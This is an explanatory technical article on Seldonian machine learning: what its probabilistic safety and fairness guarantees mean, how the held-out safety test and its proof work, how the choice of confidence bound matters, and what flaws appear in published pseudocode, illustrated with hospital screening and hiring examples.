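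Sometimes the number in a constraint comes from an outside rule. Under the 80% rule, which a California technical committee developed in 1971 for judging discrimination in hiring, an employer that hires half of its male applicants must hire at least 40% of its female applicants. The corresponding constraint function is 0.8 minus the smaller of the two ratios between the groups' hiring rates. An employer would struggle to turn the rule into a value of λ.

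The authors acknowledge that the tolerance has a further weakness, which is that a constraint gives an algorithm no reason to go further below the limit. Given large amounts of data, their regression algorithms tended to settle on differences just under ε, although the aim was to avoid discrimination as far as possible. The authors therefore made a variant that keeps the constraint and adds a penalty to the objective. The probability limit applies even if the user chooses a poor λ, because the algorithm still checks the difference against ε.

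Thomas and colleagues recommend the framework when one requirement matters more than the rest and nobody can meet it with certainty. They consider multi-objective methods more suitable when a user is trading several goals against each other. Their diabetes example uses both a constraint on low blood sugar and an objective that balances blood sugar control against the amount of insulin injected.

### Separate and joint constraints

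Each constraint has its own probability δ. A hospital that considers its overall miss rate more serious than the difference in miss rates between men and women could limit the first to 10% with δ₁ = 0.01 and the second to 5 percentage points with δ₂ = 0.05. By Boole's inequality, the probability of returning a model that breaks at least one of these limits is at most 0.06.

The hospital might instead want one probability for both limits together. The 2017 version shows how to write this as a single constraint. If g′ and g″ are the two constraint functions, the combined function is

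g(θ) = 0 if g′(θ) ≤ 0 and g″(θ) ≤ 0, and g(θ) = 1 otherwise.

With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may then return a model that breaks either limit with probability at most 0.05.

This function is easy to write but hard to estimate. There is no simple ĝ because one patient's record cannot show whether two population averages are both within their limits. A designer can instead test g′ and g″ separately, giving each half of δ. Thomas and colleagues do this for the absolute value in the hiring problem, because |d(θ)| ≤ ε requires both d(θ) ≤ ε and d(θ) ≥ −ε.

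### Behavior that the user never considered

The guarantee covers only the functions g that the user supplies. Thomas and colleagues state that the framework does not address undesirable behavior the user never considered, and does not give machines morality or human-like values.

Suppose 8% of the hospital's ill patients belong to a small ethnic group, and a model misses all of these patients and 2% of the other ill patients. Its overall miss rate is about 9.8%, so g(θ) is below 0 and the model satisfies the hospital's constraint. A lower δ would not help, because the model does not break the constraint. The hospital would need a second constraint, on the miss rate within the group, and someone would have to anticipate the problem to write it.

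Users may also foresee an undesirable behavior but be unable to express it as a formula. Hoag and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger. They say a user without technical training would find it hard to write a mathematical expression that rules this out, but that their software should still let the user mark the behavior as undesirable. One way to do this is to label past outcomes, as in the diabetes example, but this requires records or simulations in which the behavior occurs. Researchers at UMass Amherst hope that later interfaces will let users describe undesirable behavior in text or conversation, or demonstrate the behavior they want.

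## What the guarantee says and what it does not

Even when the user has chosen a good g, the condition Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ only limits how often an algorithm returns an unacceptable solution. Many readers misread it as a statement about the solution the algorithm has just returned, which is a stronger claim and can be badly wrong.

### Which term is random

The user fixes g and δ, and the designer fixes the algorithm a. The data set D is the only source of randomness, so the returned solution a(D) and its value g(a(D)) are random only because D is. Some algorithms also use random numbers, for example to split the data, and Thomas and colleagues treat these numbers as part of D.

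The probability describes what would happen over many data sets. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each collect their own records from the same population and run the same algorithm with δ = 0.05. At most about 50 of them should end up with a model that misses more than 10% of ill patients. The exact number depends on chance, so 60 would not be surprising. In general, at most about 100δ% of runs return an unacceptable solution. A hospital cannot tell from its own run whether its model is unacceptable.

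Once a real hospital has collected its single data set and run the algorithm, nothing random is left, and the model's true miss rate is either above 10% or not. δ describes the procedure that produced the model, just as the confidence level of an upper bound describes the method of computing it.

### δ and the probabilities inside g

The hospital's constraint contains two percentages. The 10% inside g is a share of ill patients and defines an unacceptable model. The 5% is the maximum share of data sets on which the algorithm may return such a model.

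Lowering either δ or the limit on the miss rate makes the test harder to pass, but only lowering the limit changes which models are acceptable. For a model with a measured miss rate of 6%, a test based on Hoeffding's bound with a limit of 10% and δ = 0.05 requires about 940 ill patients in the sample. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises this number to about 1,440, but a model that misses 9% of ill patients is still acceptable. Lowering the limit to 8% instead, while keeping δ at 0.05, raises the number to about 3,740 and makes the model that misses 9% unacceptable.

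Thomas and colleagues make the same distinction in their tumor example, where the 0.1% limit on missed malignant tumors belongs in g and δ limits the chance of drawing training data that leads to a network above it. (Their 2019 supplement at one point prints "false positives" where it means false negatives.)

Short descriptions of the framework often merge the limit in g with δ. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this example of a constraint that a Seldonian user can specify: "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%." If this means harm in at most 5% of uses, the 5% belongs in g and the user still has to choose δ. If it means that at most 5% of runs return a harmful solution, the 5% is δ and the user still has to define how much harm makes a solution harmful.

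### Two formulations that the authors rejected

The supplement discusses two simpler ways to state the goal. Both use S, the set of safe solutions. In the hospital example, S contains every model with a true miss rate of at most 10%.

**A limit on the probability that a solution is safe** would restrict the algorithm to solutions with Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ. Like the probability in the hospital's Pr(g(θ) ≤ 0) ≥ 0.95, this one is always 0 or 1, so δ has no effect. The algorithm would have to search within S, and nobody knows which solutions are in S.

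Under a limit on belief, the algorithm would require B(θ ∈ S | D) ≥ 1 − δ, where B measures how strongly the data support the claim that θ is safe. In their 2017 version, Thomas and colleagues suggest that B could be a likelihood, the probability of seeing data like D if θ is safe. B could also be based on an upper bound, so that the algorithm accepts every model whose own 95% bound is at most 10%.

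The authors object that the set of acceptable solutions would then vary with the data, while a designer's goals do not. That objection is partly a matter of taste, but the multiple comparisons problem is more serious. Suppose that, in any given sample, each of the 20 models with a true miss rate of 12% has a 5% chance that its bound falls below 10%. If these chances are independent, at least one of these models qualifies in about 64% of samples, and the algorithm returns an unsafe model each time. If no two ever qualify in the same sample, one qualifies in every sample, so the algorithm always returns an unsafe model and the probability of an unsafe result reaches its upper limit of min{1, δ|Θ|}. For a neural network with continuous weights, the number of possible solutions |Θ| is infinite, so the limit is 1.

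A Bayesian could reply that B should be a posterior probability, which combines the data with a prior (how likely each model was to be safe before anyone saw the data). If the prior is correct, any solution with a posterior probability of at least 0.95 is safe at least 95% of the time, even if the algorithm searched among millions, so the objection based on min{1, δ|Θ|} does not apply. However, the guarantee now depends on the prior, and a hospital that does not know its models' miss rates will struggle to justify one. Thomas and colleagues list a Bayesian approach among possible extensions of the framework.

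The Seldonian optimization problem avoids both difficulties by placing the limit on what the algorithm returns. Considering more solutions can make the requirement harder to meet, but it does not weaken the requirement.

### Comparison with other guarantees

Several other fields use conditions that look similar. They differ mainly in which quantity is random.

| Guarantee | Condition | Source of randomness |
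|---|---|---|
| Seldonian | Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ | Training data D |
| PAC (simplest form) | Pr(error of a(D) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ | Training data D |
| Chance constraint | Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ | Circumstances W in which the solution operates |
| Conformal risk control | E[loss] ≤ α | Calibration data and the new case |

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a theory of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Probably" refers to 1 − δ and "approximately correct" to the error tolerance ε. Thomas and colleagues describe their guarantees as similar in spirit to PAC guarantees, because in both cases the probability is over the training data.

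A small example shows how a PAC guarantee works. Suppose there are 1,000 models, one of which never makes an error, and the algorithm returns any model that makes no errors on 100 examples. A model with a true error rate above 10% passes this test with probability below 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. By Boole's inequality, we can multiply this bound by the number of models, so the chance that at least one such model passes is below 2.7%. The belief formulation omits this multiplication.

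PAC theory concerns the error that an algorithm tries to minimize and how much data is enough to make that error small. By contrast, the user of a Seldonian algorithm can choose a behavioral constraint g that conflicts with the primary objective. The Seldonian guarantee also holds for any amount of data, because the algorithm may return "No Solution Found", but it does not ensure that the algorithm will ever return a good solution.

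In a chance constraint, the solution θ is fixed and the circumstances W vary. For example, the share of environments in which a robot harms someone does not depend on any collected data. If the user knows the distribution of W, an algorithm can in principle check the constraint without a sample.

The closest relative of the Seldonian guarantee in that field is the scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed for convex problems. It replaces the known distribution of W with a random sample. The solution depends on the sample, so the guarantee needs two probabilities, one that the solution causes harm and one that the sample is unlucky. The hospital's constraint has the same two levels, but the Seldonian framework does not require convexity.

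Conformal risk control limits an average instead of the probability of a bad result. Prinster and colleagues use a version of it to mix a policy known to be safe with a more ambitious one, so that the expected loss stays at or below a user-chosen level α. They write that neither kind of guarantee strictly dominates the other. In the hospital example, an average miss rate of at most 10% would allow half of all runs to produce a model that misses 20% of ill patients, as long as the other half miss nobody. The Seldonian constraint rules this out, but it doesn't limit how bad the worst 5% of models are, so the average miss rate over all runs could be as high as 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 10% = 14.5%.

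### How often a returned solution is unsafe

Even when the constraint is satisfied with δ = 0.05, a returned solution can have more than a 5% chance of being unsafe, as the following example shows.

Suppose the hospital's algorithm runs on 100 separate data sets, and the candidate solution is unsafe in 90 runs and safe in 10. The safety test passes an unsafe candidate 5% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time. On average, the algorithm returns 4.5 unsafe models and 8 safe ones. It returns an unsafe model in 4.5% of runs, so it satisfies its constraint with δ = 0.05. But 4.5 of the 12.5 models it returns, or 36%, are unsafe.

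The calculation resembles one that doctors make about screening tests. If 50 of 1,000 people are ill, a test that detects 90% of the ill people and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones will flag about 45 ill people and about 48 healthy ones. About half of the people flagged are healthy, even though the false alarm rate is only 5%, because healthy people far outnumber ill ones.

The general rule follows from the definition of conditional probability:

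Pr(unsafe | returned) = Pr(returned and unsafe) / Pr(returned) ≤ δ / (solution rate).

The solution rate is how often the algorithm returns anything other than "No Solution Found". Because the framework counts "No Solution Found" as acceptable, the limit on the share of returned solutions that are unsafe depends on this rate. With δ = 0.05 and a solution rate of 90%, at most 5.6% of returned solutions are unsafe. At a solution rate of 50% the limit is 10%, and at 5% or lower there is no limit. The rate can fall this low when a user sets constraints that no model can meet together, like the company that wanted small differences in both average predictions and average errors. The algorithm should then rarely return a model, but every model it does return breaks a constraint.

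The 36% example is pessimistic, because a good candidate selection step would propose unsafe models less often. But the user of a single run does not know how often that step proposes unsafe models, and δ does not measure it. Lowering δ usually reduces the share of returned models that are unsafe. If δ = 0.01 cut the pass rate of safe candidates from 80% to 60%, the algorithm would return 0.9 unsafe models and 6 safe ones, and the unsafe share would fall to 13%.

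Some papers describe the guarantee as if it applied only to runs that return a solution. Prinster and colleagues write that, with high probability, a Seldonian algorithm can "certify that the solution it returns satisfies its constraints". In their experiment on exam grades, Thomas and colleagues report that their algorithms keep the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other with about 95% probability. Under the guarantee behind this figure, runs that return no solution also count as successes.

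The difference also matters when researchers report results. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) compares methods for fair prediction, including Shifty, a Seldonian algorithm that Giguere, Metevier and colleagues designed for populations whose makeup changes (*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, 2022). The comparison discards the runs in which Shifty returned "No Solution Found", up to 5 out of 10 in some settings, so its results describe only returned models. If half of all runs return nothing, a guarantee with δ = 0.05 allows up to 10% of the returned models to be unfair.

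### Several constraints and repeated runs

Thomas and colleagues write that the constraints must hold "independently", meaning separately. The definition does not imply that failures are statistically independent, and it limits the probability of at least one failure only to the sum given by Boole's inequality.

The probability of returning a model that breaks at least one constraint can be as high as the sum of the constraints' δ values. For example, an algorithm could return a model with too high a miss rate on 5% of data sets, and a model with too large a difference between men and women on a different 5%. It meets the guarantee for each constraint with δ = 0.05, but 10% of its runs return a model that breaks one of them. With five such constraints, the total could reach 25%.

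Algorithms that test a single candidate on separate data do better than the definition requires. They return a candidate only if it passes the test for every constraint. To be returned, a candidate that breaks the limit on misses must pass the test on misses, which happens with probability at most δ₁ however many other tests there are. The same applies to the other constraints, each with its own δᵢ. The probability of returning a model that breaks at least one constraint is therefore at most the largest δᵢ, provided that the bounds are exact. For a hospital with δ₁ = 0.01 and δ₂ = 0.05, this lowers the maximum probability from 0.06 to 0.05.

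The same reasoning applies to the constraint |d(θ)| ≤ ε in the hiring problem, where the regression algorithm splits δ between the upper and lower limits. A model cannot be above ε and below −ε at once, so each of the two tests could use the whole of δ. Splitting δ is safe but requires some extra data.

Each run is a new opportunity to return a bad model, so the limit on the probability of returning at least one over k runs is kδ, as with the rounds of the Daedalus algorithm. A hospital that retrains its model every month with δ = 0.05 has a limit of 60% for the year. If each month's data are new and each run has exactly a 5% chance of returning a bad model, the probability is about 46%. Thomas and colleagues suggest that confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once, could allow one δ to cover all the runs.

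### Averages and individual people

A model with g(θ) ≤ 0 is acceptable on average over a population. The hospital's 10% limit applies to the share of all ill patients who are missed, not to each patient's chance of being missed. Most classifiers always give the same answer for the same test results, so an ill patient with an unusual set of results may be certain to go undetected.

In the hiring problem with ε = 0.1, the average prediction errors for the two groups differ by at most a tenth of a point. But the smallest possible mean squared error under that constraint is about 0.91, so predictions for individual applicants are typically off by about one point.

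The guarantee can apply to one person if the population consists of that person's experiences. In the diabetes application, each history is one day in the life of a simulated patient, and the algorithm adjusts only that patient's insulin policy. The constraint then limits the chance of a change that increases low blood sugar for that patient, but only on average over days. If the score r′ counted every episode equally, a policy that caused fewer mild episodes but more severe ones could pass. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem in their main experiment by giving severe episodes a larger penalty.

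### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: the data points are independent, the model will be used on the population the data came from, and g measures what matters to the user. The algorithm cannot fully verify any of them, and a violation may be undetectable from its output.

**Independent data.** Suppose the hospital's records contain each of 50 ill patients twice, and the algorithm treats them as 100 patients. With δ = 0.05, it uses Hoeffding's margin for 100 patients, which is about 12 percentage points. For 50 independent patients, that margin only limits the probability of failure to √0.05, or about 22%. If one copy of a patient's record is in the candidate data and the other is in the safety data, the algorithm also tests the model on a patient whose data it used to choose that model. In the diabetes example, a week of flu could make consecutive days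 similar, so those seven days would provide less evidence than seven independent ones.

An algorithm that uses the t bound also assumes that sample means are normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues advise against justifying the name "Seldonian" for such an algorithm by telling users to apply it only where this assumption holds exactly, since real data will rarely satisfy it.

If the population changes, the guarantee still applies only to the old one. Suppose a model misses 5% of ill patients under 65 and 20% of older ones. If 80% of ill patients are under 65, its overall miss rate is 8%, which is acceptable. If the hospital starts to serve an older area where only half of ill patients are under 65, the same model misses 12.5%. Giguere and colleagues call this kind of change demographic shift and say that it often invalidates earlier fairness guarantees.

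Their Shifty algorithms extend the guarantee to such changes, but *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) explains that the user must also know each group's share of the new population, either exactly or within an interval. Shifty uses these shares to compute the upper bound on the held-out data, and it returns no model if the bound is too high. If the hospital knew only that between 20% and 40% of its future ill patients would be over 65, the worst case for the model above would be 11%, and the model should fail the test.

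Whether a constraint still holds after the population changes depends on how the user wrote g. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies the case in which an illness becomes more or less common within a group, while the model's input data for ill people and for healthy people in that group follow the same distributions as before. Error rates within the group, such as the miss rate, then stay the same, but the share of people the model flags changes. For example, a model that flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people flags 14% of a group in which 5% are ill, and 26% if the illness spreads to 20% of the group. A constraint that limits the difference in flagging rates between groups could therefore fail even though the model has not changed.

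Most real changes are harder to classify. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) uses income data from US states to show that a classifier trained on 2014 data may be less accurate and less fair on 2018 data. It also points out that using a model can change the population, for example if job applicants learn which phrases raise their résumé scores. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether bounds designed for shifted data could cover a future that differs slightly from the past.

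A sensible constraint g can still rely on a faulty measurement. The hospital computes its miss rate from patients whom doctors diagnosed, but some ill patients were never diagnosed. Suppose doctors diagnosed 80 of 100 ill people. If the model misses 4 of those 80 and 12 of the other 20, the recorded miss rate is 5% but the true rate is 16%. Collecting more records of the same kind would only tighten the confidence bound around the wrong number. The hiring constraint has the same weakness if the recorded aptitudes come from managers who underrate one group. A model can then satisfy |d(θ)| ≤ ε and still reproduce the managers' bias.

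## The safety test

The usual Seldonian algorithm enforces its guarantee in its last step, when it tests one finished model on data that played no part in choosing it. The whole algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data set D into candidate data D1 and safety data D2.
2. Use D1 to choose one candidate solution, θc.
3. Use D2 to compute a high-confidence upper bound U on g(θc).
4. Return θc if U ≤ 0. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

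The hospital would train a screening model on some of its records, then run it on the ill patients in the remaining records. It would add a margin for sampling error to the measured miss rate and accept the model only if the total was at most 10%.

### Why the algorithm splits the data

A model's results on the data used to choose it tend to look too good, as with the 20 screening models. The results for different patients are also not independent of each other, because changing one patient's record in D1 could change the model, and therefore the results for every other patient in D1. The records in D2 did not influence the model, so its results on them have neither problem.

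Each record can be used for candidate selection (D1) or the safety test (D2), but not both, and nobody knows the best split. Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the data in D1 and 80% in D2 in their regression algorithms. *Safety Test*, the part of the UMass Amherst group's tutorial that gives the code for this step, puts 40% in D1 and calls the choice arbitrary.

Suppose the hospital has 25,000 records, of which 1,250 belong to ill patients. If 80% of the records go into the safety data, the test has about 1,000 ill patients, and with δ = 0.05 a model with a measured miss rate of 6% passes Hoeffding's test. If only half go in, the test has about 625 ill patients, the upper bound rises to 10.9%, and the same model fails. But the 80% split leaves only about 250 ill patients for training, so the model may be worse. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, a list of extensions and open problems, suggests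 letting candidate selection draw records from the safety data until it has enough, and raises the question of when it should stop.

The tutorial's code trains the model on the first 40% of the file without shuffling. This is harmless if the data are i.i.d., but if a hospital's file is in date order, the model learns from the oldest patients and is tested on the newest. The code also returns the candidate solution whether or not it passes the safety test, with a true-or-false flag that records the result, so a program that ignores the flag could use a model that failed.

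### Proof of the guarantee

Write U(θ) for the upper bound on g(θ) that the algorithm computes from D2. The proof uses one fact about this bound, which is that for any solution θ fixed without using D2,

Pr(U(θ) < g(θ)) ≤ δ.

**Step 1.** We treat D1 as fixed. Candidate selection uses only D1, so θc is then one particular solution and g(θc) is one particular number. The data points are independent, so D2 is still a fresh sample from the population, and the fact above applies to θc.

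In step 2, suppose the candidate is acceptable, so that g(θc) ≤ 0. The algorithm then returns either θc or "No Solution Found". The framework sets g to 0 or less for "No Solution Found", so neither output can break the constraint.

If the candidate θc is unacceptable, meaning g(θc) > 0, the algorithm returns it only if U(θc) ≤ 0. The bound U(θc) would then be below the true value g(θc), which happens with probability at most δ.

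**Step 4: average over D1.** Whatever D1 contains, the probability of returning an unacceptable solution is at most δ. An average of numbers that are all at most δ is also at most δ, so

Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) = E[Pr(g(a(D)) > 0 | D1)] ≤ δ.

This is the behavioral constraint, Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, in another form.

Only unacceptable candidates can cause a failure, so the probability of returning one is at most δ × Pr(g(θc) > 0). This is a slightly stronger bound than the δ that the constraint requires.

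The probability in step 3 approaches δ only for candidates just above the limit. With 1,000 ill patients and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's test passes a model only if its measured miss rate is at most 6.1%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model with a true rate of 12% passes with probability at most about 0.1%, and one with a true rate of 15% passes with probability below one in a million. The definition of a Seldonian algorithm does not limit how bad the worst 5% of returned models can be, but the safety test makes very bad ones rare.

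### Any method may choose the candidate

Steps 1 to 4 do not specify how the algorithm chooses θc. The hospital could train a neural network, copy a model from another hospital or pick one at random, and the guarantee would still hold. Even a method designed to find unsafe models that pass the test could not push the failure rate above δ, because it has no access to the data from the patients in the test. According to UMass Amherst, the only condition is that the method must not use D2. A poor method makes the algorithm return "No Solution Found" more often, so candidate selection tries to predict the result of the test.

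The condition is easy to break by accident. An analyst who studies all the records before deciding which medical test results the model should use has already used D2, and so has one who tries a second candidate on the same safety data after the first fails. Using the size of D2 is allowed, because the number of patients in it gives no information about how any model performs on them.

The safety test's guarantee applies only to θc. Some practitioners retrain a model on all the available data after it passes a test, since more data usually gives a better model, but here that would void the guarantee because the retrained model is a different, untested solution.

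The safety test also needs unbiased estimates of g(θc). The hospital has to count ill patients, not records, when it computes the margin. If the safety data contain 20,000 records, of which 1,000 belong to ill patients, using m = 20,000 would give a Hoeffding margin of 0.9 percentage points instead of the correct 3.9.

Chittepu and colleagues provide a less obvious example. They score the harmfulness of a language model's responses with a learned cost and define g as the average cost minus a threshold τ, but their printed algorithm passes the costs to the safety test without subtracting τ. This makes no difference when τ is 0. Their candidate selection also allows a negative τ, however, and passing the printed test then shows only that the average cost is at most 0, not that it is at most τ, as their definition requires.

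### Several constraints

With several constraints, the algorithm computes one upper bound for each gᵢ, using that constraint's δᵢ, and returns the candidate only if every bound is at most 0. The proof applies to each constraint separately. A candidate that violates one constraint must still pass that constraint's own test to be returned, so no δᵢ needs a correction for the number of tests. All the tests can use the same safety data because the proof does not require their results to be independent.

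Extra constraints reduce the chance that an acceptable candidate passes. If a candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of five tests and the results are independent, it has a 33% chance of passing all five.

Confidence intervals need a correction when a single constraint combines several estimated quantities. Suppose the hospital requires the miss rates for men and women to differ by at most 10 percentage points. The classification algorithm combines the intervals using a method that UMass Amherst credits to Stephen Giguere, which requires all of them to hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The two rates each have an upper and a lower bound, so there are four bounds, and by Boole's inequality it is enough for each to fail with probability at most δ/4.

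With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 ill patients of each sex, Hoeffding's margin is then 3.3 percentage points. If the model misses 6% of the men and 7% of the women in the safety data, the calculation runs as follows:

- The interval for men is 2.7% to 9.3%, and the interval for women is 3.7% to 10.3%.
- The difference, men minus women, lies between 2.7 − 10.3 = −7.6 and 9.3 − 3.7 = 5.6 points.
- The absolute difference therefore lies between 0 and 7.6 points.
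- Subtracting the tolerance of 10 gives an upper bound on g of −2.4 points, so the model passes.

The measured difference is only 1 point, and the margins account for most of the 7.6-point bound. With a tolerance of 5 points, the model would fail the safety test.

### The screening model at a measured rate of 6%

Suppose the safety data contain 1,000 ill patients and the candidate misses 60 of them. The average of the hospital's ĝ is then −0.04. The two possible values of ĝ, 0.9 and −0.1, are 1 apart, so with δ = 0.05 Hoeffding's margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000) = 0.0387. The upper bound on g is −0.04 + 0.0387 = −0.0013. This is below 0, so the algorithm returns the model.

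With 500 ill patients and 30 misses, the average is still −0.04, but the margin grows to 0.0547. The bound on g is 0.0147, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". With the t bound, the model passes easily on the same data. The standard deviation of ĝ is about 0.238, so the margin is (0.238/√500) × 1.648, or about 0.0175, and the bound on g is about −0.0225.

The hospital can also use a third bound, the exact binomial bound, because its data are yes-or-no outcomes. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this bound in 1934. It is the true miss rate at which a sample would have this few misses only 5% of the time. Any higher rate would make such a sample even rarer. The bound assumes i.i.d. data but not normality. The table gives the upper bounds on the true miss rate for a measured rate of 6% and δ = 0.05. A model passes if its upper bound is at most 10%.

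| Ill patients in the safety data | Hoeffding | Exact binomial | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.2% | 11.5% | 9.96% |
| 500 | 11.5% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 7.4% | 7.2% |

With 100 ill patients, the t test passes any model that misses 6 or fewer. A model with a true miss rate just above 10% passes in nearly 12% of samples, more than twice what δ allows. With 500 ill patients, the t test allows up to 39 misses, and the same model passes in about 5.5% of samples, close to the intended 5%. Hoeffding's test allows at most 22 misses out of 500, and the same model passes about three times in a million. Hoeffding's test is therefore far stricter than the 5% limit the hospital asked for, and it rejects many good models.

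This happens because Hoeffding's margin ignores the measured rate. It suits a true rate near 50%, where yes-or-no data vary most, but is much too wide for a rate near 0. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), a paper on testing whether a system understands a subject, faces the same problem in showing that ridiculous answers are rare. It calls Hoeffding's bound extremely loose there and uses a Chernoff bound, which takes the rate into account. For 30 misses among 500 patients, a Chernoff bound gives about 9.0%, so the model would pass without any false assumption.

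### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

Whether the hospital's algorithm is Seldonian depends on the bound used in step 3. A **Seldonian algorithm** satisfies every behavioral constraint exactly. The four-step algorithm is Seldonian with Hoeffding's bound or the exact binomial bound, because each fails with probability at most δ at every sample size. A **quasi-Seldonian algorithm** relies on reasonable but false assumptions, so it satisfies the constraints only approximately. The four-step algorithm is quasi-Seldonian with the t bound. The steps and the proof stay the same, but the fact at the start of the proof holds only approximately, and so does the conclusion.

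Thomas and colleagues defend quasi-Seldonian algorithms mainly on the ground that exact ones can need too much data. They add that approximate bounds are common in the sciences, including high-risk medical research. They also consider weaker guarantees, such as letting an algorithm return any solution unless the data showed with high confidence that it was unacceptable, so that nobody could use those data to prove negligence. Under that rule, a hospital could use a model that missed 8 of 50 ill patients if its limit on the miss rate were above about 7%, the t-based lower bound. They find such guarantees unsatisfying and present quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a middle ground between these and exact guarantees.

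The screening example weakens the argument based on data needs, at least for constraints on rates. With 500 ill patients, the model already passes under the exact binomial bound, which is only about 0.3 points above the t bound. The argument is stronger when ĝ can take many values, as with prediction errors or importance-weighted returns, because the binomial bound does not apply and a general bound has to allow for very unfavorable distributions.

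Common use is also a weak defense, since an approximation that works well in one field can fail in another. Thomas and colleagues warn that a researcher could build a quasi-Seldonian algorithm on egregiously false assumptions that would make it irresponsible to use. They ask designers to state their assumptions and to make sure the constraints hold at least approximately for most problems. Seldonian ML, the project behind the group's software, follows the first request in a tutorial on fair classification, where it explains that its algorithms are technically quasi-Seldonian because they use the t-test.

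Thomas and colleagues' own regression algorithm also begins with a list of two assumptions. The first is that the estimated difference between the groups is normally distributed. The second is that the t-test uses the variance estimator with the lowest mean squared error, although the theory calls for the unbiased one. But the printed formula divides by m − 1, which gives the unbiased estimator. This mismatch has almost no effect on the results, because with 1,000 values the two standard deviations differ by about 0.1%, but it shows that a list of assumptions needs checking too.

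In a comparison on the hiring problem, with 200 trials for each amount of data, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a line with a difference above the tolerance of 0.1. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes did, but in fewer than 5% of trials.

This result is weak evidence of how the t bound behaves when its normality assumption is false, because the assumption is true in the hiring problem. Aptitudes and résumé scores are normally distributed within each group, so the errors of any straight line are also normal, as is the difference between two errors. The algorithm gives each side of the constraint only δ/2, so the theory predicts a failure rate of at most about 2.5%. A constraint on a rare event, such as a missed patient, would be a harder test of the bound.

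### The range in Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's bound is exact only if the algorithm uses the correct range for the values it averages. The range is easy to get wrong in the hiring problem, where each value Z is the prediction error for an applicant from group A minus the error for an applicant from group B.

Suppose aptitudes and predictions both lie between −3 and 3. One error then lies between −6 and 6, so its magnitude is at most 6 and its range is 12. The difference of two errors, Z, lies between −12 and 12, so its range is 24, which is twice the range of one error and four times its largest magnitude.

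The 2019 pseudocode calls this number b and describes it in three ways. The routine that computes Hoeffding's bound correctly describes b as the range of the averaged variable. The routines that form the values Z describe it as an upper bound on "the range of possible prediction errors", and the main algorithm describes it as an upper bound on the magnitude of one prediction error. Each routine passes b to the next unchanged, so a user who followed the main algorithm's description would enter 6 where the calculation needs 24, and the margin would be a quarter of the correct size.

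Too small a value of b weakens the guarantee. Because the two applicants in a pair are independent, a more general form of Hoeffding's inequality, which allows a separate range for each variable, applies to their individual errors. It shows that b = √2 × 12, or about 17, is enough. The intended limit on the probability of passing an unacceptable line is 2.5% for each side of the constraint, but the inequality limits it only to about 16% with b = 12 and about 63% with b = 6. Actual failure rates would probably be much lower, because Hoeffding's bound is very cautious. The descriptions also don't include the value used in the experiments. But the claim that an algorithm is Seldonian rests on the proof, which requires a large enough b.

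Any fixed range is an approximation in the hiring problem. Aptitudes are assumed to lie between −3 and 3, but a normal distribution has no limits, and about 2.3% of group A would have an aptitude above 3. Solving this problem requires a measure of aptitude that has a maximum and a minimum, such as a grade. A steep enough line can also produce a prediction of any size, but a designer can cut off predictions at −3 and 3.

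### Machine-checked proofs

*Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, the home page of Seldonian ML's software, lists machine-checked proofs of the safety and fairness guarantees among the research that the framework has prompted. In a machine-checked proof, people write every step in a formal language and a program verifies each one. The group's published proofs cover part of the argument for the guarantees.

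*Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yeager, Moss and colleagues, 2022) uses the HOL4 proof checker to verify Hoeffding's inequality, that importance sampling gives unbiased estimates, and the confidence interval that follows from the two. Seldonian reinforcement learning uses such an interval to test a new policy on data collected under an old one.

Their proof of Hoeffding's inequality follows the standard one. Let S be the sum of n independent variables, the i-th of which lies between aᵢ and bᵢ. For any s > 0, the probability that S exceeds its expected value by t or more is

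1. at most e^(−st) × E[e^(s(S − E[S]))], by Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be large;
2. equal to e^(−st) times a product of n separate expected values, one for each variable, as far as that limit is concerned, because the variables are independent;
3. at most e^(−st) × exp(s² Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)² / 8), by a lemma of Hoeffding's about variables with a limited range.

Choosing s = 4t / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)² minimizes the last expression and gives exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²). The safety test needs the bound for an average that is too low, which follows from applying the result to −Z. The second step would fail if the algorithm tested θc on D1, because the results would no longer be independent.

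Earlier hand proofs for importance sampling covered either separate options, such as two advertisements, or a continuous range of options. Yeager and colleagues also gave a proof that covers both cases and policies that mix the two. For example, an insulin policy might add a random amount to the doctor's dose and set any amount beyond a lower or upper limit to that limit. Doses between the limits then vary continuously, but each limit has a positive probability.

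Formal checking also makes every condition explicit. The new policy must never take an action that the old policy would never take in the same situation, because the records cannot contain evidence about that action. The weighted return must also have a known range.

Yeager and colleagues list no results for the split into D1 and D2, the averaging step in the proof of the guarantee, or the t bound. The first two are short enough to check by hand. The t bound cannot have a general proof, because it is false for most distributions. Yeager and colleagues also leave the correctness of the software to future work.

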